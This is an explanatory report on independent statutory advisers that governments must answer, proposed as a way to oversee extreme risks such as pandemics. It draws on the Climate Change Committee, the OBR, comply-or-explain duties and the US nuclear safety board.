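# Independent statutory advisers with a duty on government to respond, as a model for overseeing extreme risks

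## What an independent statutory adviser is and why one is proposed for extreme risks

An independent statutory adviser is a public body created by an Act of Parliament to advise on government policy or assess it. The body decides for itself what to say. It cannot decide policy, and ministers may reject everything it recommends, but they normally have a legal duty to respond, which means they must publish a reply, usually by a deadline.

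The best-known British examples are the Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and the public finances. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the Institute for Government's *Managing extreme risks* and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* propose something similar for extreme risks, meaning low-probability events or processes that could cause mass death or disable essential systems across a country or the world. Pandemics are the obvious example. Another is a severe solar storm, which the Lords committee thought could disable grid transformers for weeks or months, with about twelve hours' notice.

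### What sets an adviser apart from other public bodies

A regulator can refuse a licence or impose a fine, and a firm that disobeys it breaks the law. An adviser has neither power, and it directs its advice at the government. In September 2026 the Climate Change Committee set out the conditions under which a bigger Heathrow Airport would fit Britain's legal climate targets. The Straits Times' *Heathrow Airport expansion at odds with Britain’s climate goals* (2026) quoted the committee's chair, Nigel Topping: "Those conditions do not exist today." The government still supports the expansion, and the committee has no power to stop it.

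An auditor, such as the National Audit Office, examines how departments have spent public money, while an adviser mostly assesses whether present plans will reach a future goal. The two roles overlap in practice, because the Climate Change Committee also covers progress to date in its yearly report to Parliament. But a department could spend its pandemic budget honestly and efficiently while planning for the wrong disease, and an auditor of spending might well miss that mistake.

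The internal expert committee is the arrangement most similar to an independent statutory adviser, and the one most likely to be set up instead. In its January 2025 response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government offered eight standing groups of technical and scientific experts to challenge its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified assessment of the most serious acute risks. (A reduced version is published as the National Risk Register.) Each group would have an independent chair and set its own agenda. This would improve on the system the House of Lords committee found in 2021, in which nine expert groups scrutinised parts of the assessment and outsiders could not easily find out who their members were. But the new groups would still exchange their views with "lead officials", and experts who advise in private have little recourse if officials disregard their advice.

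Ministers can also close internal bodies without asking Parliament. They closed their own National Security Council subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, which had signed off the 2019 risk assessment. It stopped work in July 2019, a few months before the first cases of Covid-19.

The remaining option is a department with a minister and a budget. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, told the Lords committee that a resilience ministry would be "starved of funds in just the same way for just the same reasons". He argued that no minister for resilience would have the rank to make the Prime Minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer spend more on something that is not happening. This is a good argument against a ministry, but it only partly supports an adviser. The Chancellor could refuse an adviser too, but would have to do so in public.

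An adviser would not take any powers away from ministers. In its January 2025 reply, the UK government insisted that it "will always remain responsible and accountable for policy and resource allocation decisions", and it would remain so under this model.

### The chain of leverage

An independent statutory adviser cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, so its influence depends on its mandate, its protected independence, published assessments that the government must answer, and the pressure that Parliament, courts, markets and the press then apply.

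Parliament sets the adviser's subject, and often its timetable, in an Act, so a minister who would prefer no report this year cannot prevent one. For example, the Climate Change Act requires a yearly progress report on emissions. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) went to Parliament under section 8 of the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011.

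An adviser's independence rests only partly on law. The three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee take full responsibility for the judgements in the forecast, and no minister can rewrite them. But they rely on others for their material. For the October 2026 forecast, they commissioned tax and spending figures from government departments and went through them with the officials responsible. Their right to ten weeks' notice of a Budget comes from a memorandum of understanding with the Treasury and two other departments. Ministers also have a large say in who sits on such bodies and how much money they get. A government could therefore probably weaken an adviser a good deal without amending the Act that set it up.

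The law also requires the adviser's assessment to be published and, under some statutes, the government to reply. The duty to reply is weaker than it sounds, because a minister can comply by answering "no". It is still useful because it lets other people compare the adviser's assessment with the government's answer.

Almost everything those other people do is political. The exception is the courts, where a judge can use judicial review to examine whether a minister acted lawfully, including whether the minister carried out a duty in the Act, but not whether the policy was wise.

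Parliament's part depends on members taking an interest. In November 2026 the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero (ESNZ) Committee criticised the government for failing to act on the Climate Change Committee's recommendations, and complained in particular about slow progress on adaptation. The MPs did not have to build their own technical case, because they could measure the government against the adviser's clear recommendations. Like the adviser, though, they could not make ministers act.

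Markets matter more for the OBR than for any other adviser, because investors who lend to the government read its forecasts. On Budget day in October 2026, the OBR forecast about £18 billion more borrowing for the year than it had in March, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed that his margin for error in 2029/30 had shrunk from £26 billion to £15 billion. Yet LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) reported that the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by 0.02 percentage points. Investors may have expected worse, and a single day is thin evidence. No market of comparable size prices the state of a country's pandemic stockpiles, so a preparedness adviser would have to do without this kind of pressure from investors.

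The press can report an adviser's findings within hours, as *Healey faces '£11bn hole' as growth slashed and inflation to rise* (Alencar, 2026) did with the OBR's view of the Budget that afternoon. A climate example from the following month better shows what publicity can and cannot achieve. Ministers were reviewing the Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate, which requires carmakers to sell a rising share of electric cars. The required share was 33 per cent for 2026 and is due to reach 80 per cent in 2030, and every new car must be electric by 2035. On 18 November Topping wrote to the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, and the Climate Change Committee released its warning in *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living* (2026). The committee said that if the government weakened the mandate, the UK would probably miss the climate targets set by Parliament. Citing the government's own impact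 assessment, it added that lower targets could mean up to 15 million more barrels of oil a year by 2030.

Eastern Eye's *UK climate goals at risk if electric vehicle targets are cut* reported both the warning and the government's reply. A spokesperson said the government still intended to phase out new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 and to have all new cars and vans be zero-emission from 2035, and that the review would not change this. Publicity had produced a quick reply, but the quoted reply did not address Topping's complaint, which was about the yearly quotas leading up to those dates. A duty to respond to an assessment formally, in writing, is meant to produce a better answer. Whether the letter changed the policy is unknown, since ministers had yet to announce their decision.

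### Three British templates

Proposals for an extreme-risk adviser usually start from the examples of the Climate Change Committee and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The National Infrastructure Commission is a useful third example because it did similar work without a statutory basis.

| | Climate Change Committee | Office for Budget Responsibility | National Infrastructure Commission |
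|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2008 | 2010 | 2015 |
| Legal basis | Climate Change Act 2008 | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 | No Act; a charter from the Treasury |
| What it publishes | Yearly progress reports on emissions; advice on carbon budgets, the five-year legal caps on emissions; reports on climate risk and adaptation | Forecasts of the economy and public finances, with a judgement on the government's fiscal targets | Until 2025, assessments of long-term infrastructure needs |
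| What the government must do in reply | Lay a response to the progress report before Parliament | Use the forecasts, or explain to Parliament why not | Nothing in law; ministers promised a response |
| Status in late 2026 | Active; the Conservative Party has promised to repeal the Act | Active | Closed; functions moved to a government unit on 1 April 2025 |

No Act created the commission, so it strictly falls outside this section's definition. Its end shows why the definition includes the word "statutory", because ministers did not need Parliament to repeal a law. According to The OTR Group's *What Is NISTA?* (2026), a digest of official web pages, the commission's functions went to the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, a joint unit that reports to the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The work therefore moved inside the government that the commission had been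 assessing.

A government with a majority can abolish a statutory adviser by repealing the Act that created it. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal the Climate Change Act 2008, for reasons that Ward (2025) disputed in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Statute still gives an adviser some protection, because the government has to introduce a repeal bill, defend it in both Houses and win the votes, which takes time and happens in public.

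### Why extreme risks invite the model

The case for an independent statutory adviser begins with governments' weak incentive to prepare for extreme risks. Preparation costs money now, and if it works, or if the disaster never comes, voters see no benefit. Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who worked on risk communication at Cambridge, told the House of Lords committee that any one major risk will probably not materialise during a given government's term, so no government has a reason to prepare for it, and those that do may look wasteful.

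If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one in a five-year parliament is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. A minister who does nothing about it will get away with it about nineteen times out of twenty. But if there are twenty such risks, all independent, the chance that at least one happens in the same five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In this illustrative case, it can be reasonable for each minister to neglect each risk, even though at least one will probably happen. Somebody therefore has to look at all the risks together, over a longer period than a minister's time in the job. The argument is much weaker for more frequent events. An event with a 10 per cent annual chance has about a 41 per cent chance of happening within a parliament, which gives a politician more reason to anticipate it.

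Several of the committee's witnesses blamed the Treasury for making matters worse. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, said that departments put money into what is happening now and little into what might happen. Some of the criticism was of the Treasury's method for appraising public spending, set out in its *Green Book*. The method discounts future benefits, so a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is valued today at *B*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, £100 of damage avoided in thirty years' time is valued at roughly £36. Multiplying that by a small probability reduces it further, so even a catastrophe counts for little. Letwin thought the method unsuited to spending that is really a form of insurance.

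The accounting may not be the main obstacle, though. The committee also cited research that found the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the costs. That average covers disasters in general, so it is a poor guide to the return on preparing for a once-in-a-century blackout. But if the true ratio is anything like it, the benefits of plenty of preparation would exceed the costs even under ordinary accounting, and governments still don't do it. This suggests that the obstacle is political, and an adviser might help with that.

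The other half of the case for an independent adviser is that governments check their own risk assessments. Officials in each department assess the risks in their own area, the Cabinet Office compiles the results, and senior officials and ministers sign them off. Before Covid-19, the public register produced by this system suggested that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people, even though the system had an international reputation as a model of good practice. The official in charge of the process, as well as its critics, saw a need for more outside challenge. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the Lords committee that finding "genuinely independent but genuinely expert voices" was probably his highest priority for the next round.

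*Managing extreme risks* (Hodgkin and Sasse, 2022), a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, makes this point most fully. It drew on interviews and a roundtable with officials and outside experts, and found that because external scrutiny was limited, preparedness was generally assessed only when a crisis occurred. The finding rests on these people's accounts rather than a count of reviews, but the pandemic fits it. Departments had identified a pandemic as a key risk but had not planned for closing schools or supporting the economy. Nobody outside had checked for this, and the gaps came to light when the plans were already in use.

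That example also suggests that an adviser would need to be good at getting the government to prepare for known threats, because a better list of threats would not be enough. The government knew about the danger of a pandemic, which had ranked in the top tier of security risks for a decade. Although it badly misjudged the toll of a new disease, its failure was that it did not turn a known danger into plans, staff and supplies.

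The Institute for Government first recommended changes inside government. It wanted departments to keep day-to-day control of risks, a stronger Cabinet Office unit to hold them to account, and a powerful minister to chair a new cabinet committee. Dunton (2022), in *Government needs ‘fundamental culture change’ to risk management after Covid*, described the underlying scheme, which businesses call "three lines of defence". It separates managing a risk from overseeing that work and from auditing it. The institute said the new government should then "consider" an external body like the Climate Change Committee or the OBR.

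Parliament could in principle do the outside scrutiny itself, and for a while it did. The Lords committee heard 85 witnesses and saw a classified version of the risk assessment before it dissolved. The government had accepted most of its recommendations, but, as the Institute for Government's *Parliament should do more to scrutinise the government’s plans for emergency response* pointed out, nobody in Parliament was left to check whether ministers carried them out. A temporary committee, like a minister, is likely to be gone before a rare event happens. A permanent body with a yearly duty to report would probably still be there, but it would need to see enough information to judge the government's work. Even some of the public agencies that the government asked to review its risk assessment lacked the security clearance to read all of it.

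## The duty to respond, from a laid reply to comply or explain

Depending on the wording of the statute, a minister with a duty to respond might only have to send a paragraph of thanks, or might have to answer every recommendation and justify every refusal. One of the stronger wordings is "comply or explain", a phrase best known from rules for companies. It requires the recipient to follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so.

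### From company boards to public bodies

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee on company governance, chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, investors were losing confidence in listed companies, partly because the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck had collapsed soon after publishing apparently healthy accounts.

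The Cadbury Committee's *The Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) offered a voluntary code of best practice. The Stock Exchange would require every listed company registered in the UK to state whether it complied and to give reasons wherever it did not. Shareholders could then decide whether the reasons were good enough.

Comply or explain doesn't transfer exactly to government. One code had to suit hundreds of different companies, so a company could have a good reason to depart from it. An adviser to government writes its recommendations for one recipient, so a minister who says they are a bad fit needs a stronger justification. On the other hand, shareholders who dislike an explanation can sell their shares, and the Exchange could censure a company that failed to report. Citizens have no equivalent of selling, and the closest equivalent of the Exchange for ministers is Parliament,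 where the government usually has a majority.

Public law had versions of "comply or explain" before the Cadbury report came out in December 1992. The US Congress had imposed one on the Energy Secretary in 1988, and British ministers already had to give an advisory committee on social security a reasoned reply. The report made the idea famous, and later statutes on financial regulation closely resemble it.

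### Five duties in order of strength

The table ranks the legal forms by how much freedom each leaves to a minister who would prefer not to engage.

| Duty | What a reluctant minister can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the adviser's report | Ignore it | The basic duty on ministers who receive a Low Pay Commission report |
| Reply by a deadline | Answer the easy points and skip the rest | The reply to the Climate Change Committee's progress report |
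| Reply to each recommendation | Reject one with little argument | The US Energy Secretary's first answer to the nuclear safety board |
| Follow or give reasons | Give a bad reason | The Low Pay Commission, the Social Security Advisory Committee and the Financial Policy Committee |
| Follow or give reasons that the adviser may judge publicly | Stand by a reason that the adviser has called inadequate | The European Systemic Risk Board |

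The Treasury must use the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts or explain why not, which puts this duty in the "follow or give reasons" group. A minister can still refuse under any of these duties, but the exact wording affects how hard it is to refuse.

The Low Pay Commission recommends minimum wage rates. Under the National Minimum Wage Act 1998, as first passed, a minister must lay a statement of reasons before both Houses after rejecting the commission's recommendations, adopting only some of them, setting a different rate or adding a rule the commission didn't propose. The Act sets no deadline for this statement, but it lets the minister set one for the commission's report and go ahead without the commission's advice if the report is late. An adviser on extreme risks would need more control over its own timetable.

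The rules for the Social Security Advisory Committee deal better with the problem of late replies. Ministers must normally send the committee their draft benefit regulations. When they lay the final regulations before Parliament, they must also lay the committee's report and a statement of how far they have followed its recommendations, with reasons where they have not. (If Parliament is away, they have until the second sitting day after laying the regulations.) This ties the explanation to something the minister wants, which is the new regulations. The arrangement would be hard to copy for extreme risks, where the usual failure is inaction, because a minister who neglects to plan for a blackout has no regulations to lay.

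There is some evidence that ministers take the committee's objections seriously. Lord Mackay of Ardbrecknish told the House of Lords that six of the committee's reports since 1989 had advised against proceeding with regulations as drafted (Hansard, 1995). Ministers accepted that advice in September 1991 and withdrew another proposal that November, but rejected the committee's advice in November 1992. They later published the Social Security Advisory Committee's *The Draft Social Security (Incapacity for Work) (General) Amendment Regulations 2003* (2005) together with a statement withdrawing the regulations. Ministers may have had other reasons to retreat, but the procedure gave them a chance to do so before the rules took effect.

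Ministers can also make regulations first and consult afterwards if they think the matter is too urgent to wait. Minutes from the Social Security Advisory Committee (2022) record a meeting that May at which officials presented regulations already in force, because the minister had invoked urgency. Such an exception is hard to avoid, and it would matter a lot in a pandemic, when almost everything is urgent. This is a reason to focus an extreme-risk adviser's work on plans made in advance, since a government can hardly claim it has no time to reply about those.

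The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers to the whole financial system. It can make recommendations to two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. If the committee invokes the comply-or-explain duty, the regulator must act "as soon as reasonably practicable" or tell the committee how far it has not acted, and why. The committee chooses which recommendations carry the duty, so it can reserve the duty for the most important ones.

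The recipients here are regulators, though, so the example gives only limited support for placing the same duty on ministers. The Financial Services Act 2012 also requires the committee to respond to recommendations from the Treasury. The committee must say whether it intends to act on them and give reasons if not, and the Treasury must publish the response and lay it before Parliament.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the European Union created in 2010 after the financial crisis, has the strongest wording of the group. Its founding regulation, number 1092/2010, uses an "act or explain" rule. Each recommendation comes with a timetable, and the governments or authorities that receive it must report what they have done and provide "adequate justification" for any inaction. The board then decides whether the justification is adequate, and the British duties include no similar test. If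 it finds the justification inadequate, it informs the recipient and the Council of member states' ministers. If the recommendation was published, the European Parliament can invite the board's chair to present the finding. The board decides case by case whether to publish recommendations, so some of these findings stay private.

### An adviser on rare nuclear accidents

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is probably the closest existing example of an extreme-risk adviser to which government has a strong duty to respond. It advises the Energy Secretary, whose department both runs and regulates the sites where the United States builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a September 2025 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the risks the Board oversees as high-consequence but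 low-probability. It reports that the Board has a staff of about 110 and oversees about 100 facilities. The Board cannot make rules or impose penalties.

An accident at one of these sites would do far less damage than a severe pandemic, but the Secretary has the same weak incentive to prepare, and safety work can also slow production.

The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) lays down this procedure:

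1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and its supporting analysis at least 30 days before issuing the final version. The Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board issues the recommendation, publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of that publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in writing, in whole or in part, and describe what the department will do. The Board can grant up to 45 more days. The Secretary publishes this answer too, and the public can comment again.
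4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning and send it to six committees of Congress.
5. For anything the Secretary accepts, the department owes the Board an implementation plan within 90 days of the published final decision. It can take 45 days more if it explains the delay to the Board and Congress.
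6. The department has one year to carry out the plan. If it needs longer, the Secretary must tell Congress why and when it will finish. If the Secretary decides that the work is unaffordable or would interfere with the required weapons stockpile, the President and Congress must both receive a report.

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation straight away, these periods add up to about 165 days from the draft to the plan, or 255 days with both 45-day extensions. When the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the decision passes to the President, who must give Congress reasons. Classified information is left out of the published documents, but the Secretary must still respond.

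The fourth step is the most useful for designing a British equivalent. Most duties to respond end with the minister's reply, whatever its quality. Here, if the Secretary refuses the Board's advice, the Board must reconsider the advice, the Secretary must reconsider the refusal, and Congress reads the result.

### The Board's record

The department's own report to Congress, Department of Energy (2026), and the Board's letters show what happened to four recent recommendations.

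| Recommendation | Secretary's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-1, hazards at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas | Accepted | The Board closed it in January 2025 |
| 2019-2, tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina | Rejected | The Board asked for yearly progress reports; the department missed the one due in April 2026 |
| 2020-1, nuclear safety requirements | Accepted in 2021 | The department finished 11 of 17 milestones before October 2024, then gave notice of three delays |
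| 2023-1, moving radioactive material within sites | Accepted | The plan of October 2024 had six deliverables; the department sent one in August 2025 |

The last of these shows the kind of gap an outside body can find. The Board issued the recommendation in January 2024, after finding that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

*Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a senior department official, still listed the tritium recommendation among ongoing nuclear safety priorities in April 2026, despite its rejection. But the progress report that the Board had requested was by then several weeks overdue. Accepted recommendations have not always been completed within the year that the statute allows.

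Formal recommendations are also a small part of the Board's work. In the 2024 financial year it sent 20 letters with technical reports, ten of which required the department to report back. The following year the department supplied over 3,000 documents and completed 13 such responses. Counting accepted recommendations would miss most of the Board's influence, and four cases are too few to give a meaningful acceptance rate.

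### Late replies and an empty board

The procedure depends on the Board having members. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and three make a quorum. The Board last had all five in 2017. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025, when the chair's term ended. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on 18 October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027.

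DNFSB (2025) responded to his departure by calling for timely nominations. A month later, its inspector general noted that the Senate had formally received none (DNFSB OIG, 2025). In July 2026, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) still described Lee as the only member.

Slow appointments are partly to blame. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, and both members serving in 2025 had waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. One of them took office nearly two years into her term. After bitter disputes on the Board, Congress had also tightened the rules in its defence act for 2020, allowing members to stay past their terms only to preserve a quorum. That exception no longer applied by October 2025, because the Board had no quorum.

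Staff continued their technical reviews. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, mentions a report from that October on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. But GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the Board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings, and would essentially be able to offer only "non-binding advice". The Secretary could always reject the Board's advice, but when that year ran out in January 2026, the Board lost its power to make the Secretary answer. A government can therefore disable a strong duty to respond by leaving seats empty, without repealing or breaking the duty.

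The department's replies got worse over the same period. In January 2026 Lee told Congress that material was overdue, though the department had not formally refused any request. By July, the Board had the most significant access problems in its history, according to DNFSB (2026). The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. It had answered three of the Board's reporting requirements and met none of the outstanding commitments in its implementation plans. The Board had written to the Secretary on 29 April asking for a way forward by 30 May, but had received no reply. Among other things, the Board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.

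This is the Board's side of the dispute. The department's nuclear security agency argued that some meetings were "pre-decisional" or mostly concerned facilities outside the Board's remit, and it supplied some documents with passages removed. The argument about remit may have merit in particular cases. The "pre-decisional" argument is weaker, because the law forbids the Board to publish protected deliberative information it receives, which suggests that Congress expected it to receive some.

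It is also hard to say whether the loss of quorum encouraged the refusals. Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the Board's status did not affect their daily dealings with it. The department was also rewriting its safety rules and increasing production at the same time. The Board said the department had cooperated fully for most of three decades.

The duty to report denials kept working. Every six months, the Board must tell Congress which information requests the department has denied, and it treats very late answers as "constructive" denials. This keeps silence from passing as a pending reply and puts the dispute on the public record. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026), a news story that November, drew on the July letter, but publicity had not settled the dispute by then.

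### Acceptance in principle and empty explanations

British governments sometimes accept a recommendation "in principle", which can mean that they share the aim but promise no money, date or action. A statute that requires only a response does not prevent this. The social security wording is better because it requires the minister to state how far they have given effect to the advice, so a minister who has only agreed with it must say so. The American procedure goes further by requiring a plan within 90 days.

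Even so, the Secretary accepted recommendation 2020-1 in 2021, and the Board was still waiting for parts of it to be carried out five years later. As with the recommendations of the Lords committee on extreme risks, acceptance achieves little unless following it up remains someone's job after the minister who accepted has left office.

Bad explanations are harder to legislate against, as some evidence from the company code suggests. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied whether 245 non-financial companies complied with the code from 1998 to 2004, and what they said when they did not. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard explanations, which tell a shareholder little about that company's reasons. These explanations still satisfied the rule, because it set no standard for their quality.

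Readers can also cause problems. *Corporate Governance*, a later report on the British code, criticised "box ticking", in which shareholders or their advisers check only whether a company has complied and ignore its circumstances. If readers treat every departure as a fault, a company gains little by explaining one carefully, and may comply with a rule that doesn't suit it.

Ministers will often have strong reasons of cost or politics to refuse a recommendation, and a vague explanation may be the safest thing to publish. Shareholders received a lot of boilerplate even though they own the company and can vote against its directors. There is no obvious reason to expect better explanations from a minister about a disaster that most voters have never considered, unless the adviser can say publicly that an explanation is inadequate and a parliamentary committee is willing to pursue it.

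## The Climate Change Committee's cycle of advice, assessment and reply

The Climate Change Act 2008 gives ministers two duties to respond to the Climate Change Committee. When they set a carbon budget, they must adopt the level the committee recommends or publish their reasons for choosing another. When the committee reports on ministers' progress, they only have to reply. Ministers have accepted nearly all of the committee's advice under the first duty and much less under the second.

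### From the 2050 target to the October reply

The Act originally set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero, which means that by 2050 the UK must remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits. Carbon budgets divide the path to this target into five-year stages. The first three steps below happen once for each budget, and the last two happen every year.

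1. The committee advises ministers on the level of the budget and how to meet it.
2. Ministers propose a level. If it differs from the committee's, they must publish their reasons.
3. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the order that sets the budget. The government then has a legal obligation to meet it, which campaigners have tried to enforce in court.
4. In June, under section 36 of the Act, the committee reports to Parliament on progress.
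5. In October, under section 37, ministers lay a reply before Parliament.

The second step is a true comply-or-explain duty. This suits carbon budgets because the committee recommends a single number, so anyone can see whether ministers have adopted it. Ministers also have a deadline, which for the seventh budget was June 2026, eleven and a half years before the budget begins.

The government's duty to reply to the yearly progress report is weaker. Each report contains dozens of recommendations to several departments, and the government can answer a recommendation by promising to return to the subject later.

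### Seven budgets

The table compares the committee's advice on each budget with the level Parliament approved. Figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (MtCO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Only the last two of the seven legislated budgets include international aviation and shipping. The final column is based on the committee's yearly report to Parliament, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

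| Budget | Recommended | Legislated | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2008–2012 | A path to a 34% cut by 2020, or 42% if the world agreed a climate deal | 3,018, on the 34% path | Met |
| Second, 2013–2017 | Same advice | 2,782, on the 34% path | Met |
| Third, 2018–2022 | Same advice | 2,544, on the 34% path | Met |
| Fourth, 2023–2027 | 1,950 | 1,950 | Very likely to be met |
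| Fifth, 2028–2032 | 1,765 with international shipping | 1,725 without it | Credible plans for all the cuts |
| Sixth, 2033–2037 | 965 | 965 | Credible or fairly low-risk plans for about three-fifths of the cuts |
| Seventh, 2038–2042 | 535 | 535 | Not yet scored |

Labour, coalition and Conservative governments have all set carbon budgets at or very close to the level the committee recommended. The fifth budget differs from the committee's figure only because of accounting, and the two match if shipping is left out of both. For the first three budgets, ministers chose the less demanding of two options, but the committee had made the tougher one conditional on a global deal, which was not reached.

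Ministers have therefore rarely had to explain a departure from the committee's advice. They may have accepted the recommended number to avoid a public argument with their own advisers, in which case the duty works well without being invoked. They may also have found the number easy to accept because other people would have to meet it.

### The seventh budget

The committee gave its advice on the seventh budget in February 2025. It recommended cutting emissions to 87 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). The corresponding budget was 535 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the five years from 2038 to 2042, or 107 million tonnes a year. The UK emitted 407 million tonnes in 2025, so yearly emissions would have to fall by about three-quarters.

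The committee wanted the total to include the UK's share of international aviation and shipping. It also wanted ministers to plan to meet the budget without buying credits for emissions cuts made abroad, and to publish draft policies before Parliament voted.

Ministers put off their decision in the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), laid before Parliament that October. They pointed MPs to the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan, published the same day, instead of providing draft policies for the seventh budget. They argued that continuing the plan's policies would deliver most of the cuts after 2037. But the plan covers only the fourth, fifth and sixth budgets, so MPs had to infer how the country would meet the seventh.

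The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee backed the 535 figure in March 2026, ministers then accepted it, and Parliament voted the budget into law. The Act didn't require ministers to explain why they followed the advice, but they did. According to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026), their reasons were that the budget would reduce families' exposure to fossil fuel price shocks, bring economic and health benefits, and fit the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. The war in Iran had just caused the second such price shock in a few years, which probably strengthened the case for the budget.

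On 11 June, the Environmental Audit Committee published ministers' reply to the MPs as *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). According to Beyond the Vote's summary, also titled *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), ministers promised plans for individual sectors and more parliamentary scrutiny, but rejected or deferred several requests for detailed delivery planning, citing constraints in the Act.

This can reasonably be defended, since a detailed heating policy for 2041 written in 2026 would soon be out of date. Still, Parliament approved the number without a full account of how to reach it. The committee's condition on foreign credits may also be hard to maintain, since the government's plan for the sixth budget already relies on such credits for international aviation.

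### How the committee scores a plan

In 2026 it is too early to tell whether the government will meet a target for 2030, so the Climate Change Committee (2026) estimates in four steps how much of the required emissions cut is backed by credible policies.

1. It estimates what emissions would be without the policies it wants to assess. It starts from the government's projections, then adjusts them so that policies already in force, such as the electric-car sales targets, count as part of the effort.
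2. It subtracts the target. The UK has promised to cut emissions by at least 68 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. That means 291 million tonnes a year, or 157 million below the baseline.
3. It divides the 157 million tonnes among the policies in the government's plan. If part of a policy looks much riskier than the rest, the committee splits it and scores the parts separately.
4. It judges each part on the state of the policy and on results so far, such as sales of electric cars and installations of heat pumps.

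A market that is growing strongly can earn a good score without further government action. Otherwise the committee looks for funding, a timetable and the removal of practical barriers. It sorts the cuts needed for 2030 like this:

| Score | Meaning | Share of the cut | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible plan | Money, practical support and timetable in place, or strong results already | 44% | Contracted renewable power, most of the growth in electric cars |
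| Some risks | A policy exists but may need adjustment | 15% | Heavy goods vehicles, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | No clear timetable, or a serious obstacle to delivery | 19% | Low-carbon heating in homes beyond existing grants |
| Insufficient plan | No plan, or one that gives no confidence | 4% | Heating in public and commercial buildings |
| Outside the plan | No government policy claims this cut | 17% | Further policies still to come |

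(The shares add up to 99 per cent because of rounding.)

The top two groups make up 59 per cent of the required cut, or 93 million tonnes. They would bring emissions to about 60 per cent below 1990 levels, short of the promised 68 per cent.

Part of the shortfall is evident from the government's own plan, without relying on the committee's judgement. Ministers say they are committed to the 2030 target of 68 per cent, but the plan reaches only 65 per cent that year and 68 per cent in 2032. In November 2026 the ESNZ Committee of MPs called for an immediate national strategy on electrification to close the gap.

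Ministers can answer that the 2030 target is a pledge under the Paris Agreement and does not appear in the Climate Change Act. They are doing well against the carbon budgets set under the Act. Emissions in 2025 were already 11 per cent below the yearly average that the fourth budget allows for its last two years, and the committee found credible plans for the whole of the fifth budget.

The committee replies that Parliament set both budgets before it adopted net zero, so meeting them exactly would leave too much to do in the 2030s. This seems right, and the government chose the 2030 target itself. But an adviser that judges ministers against something other than their legal duty makes it easy for them to claim success, so it would be better if the legal duty matched the standard the adviser uses.

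The scores also depend on expert judgement about markets, which the affected industries dispute. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the car industry's trade body, attacked the 2026 report for its "heroic assumption" that electric models would make up 95 per cent of new car and van sales by 2030. If carmakers are right about demand, the committee has overestimated how much faster the government could act.

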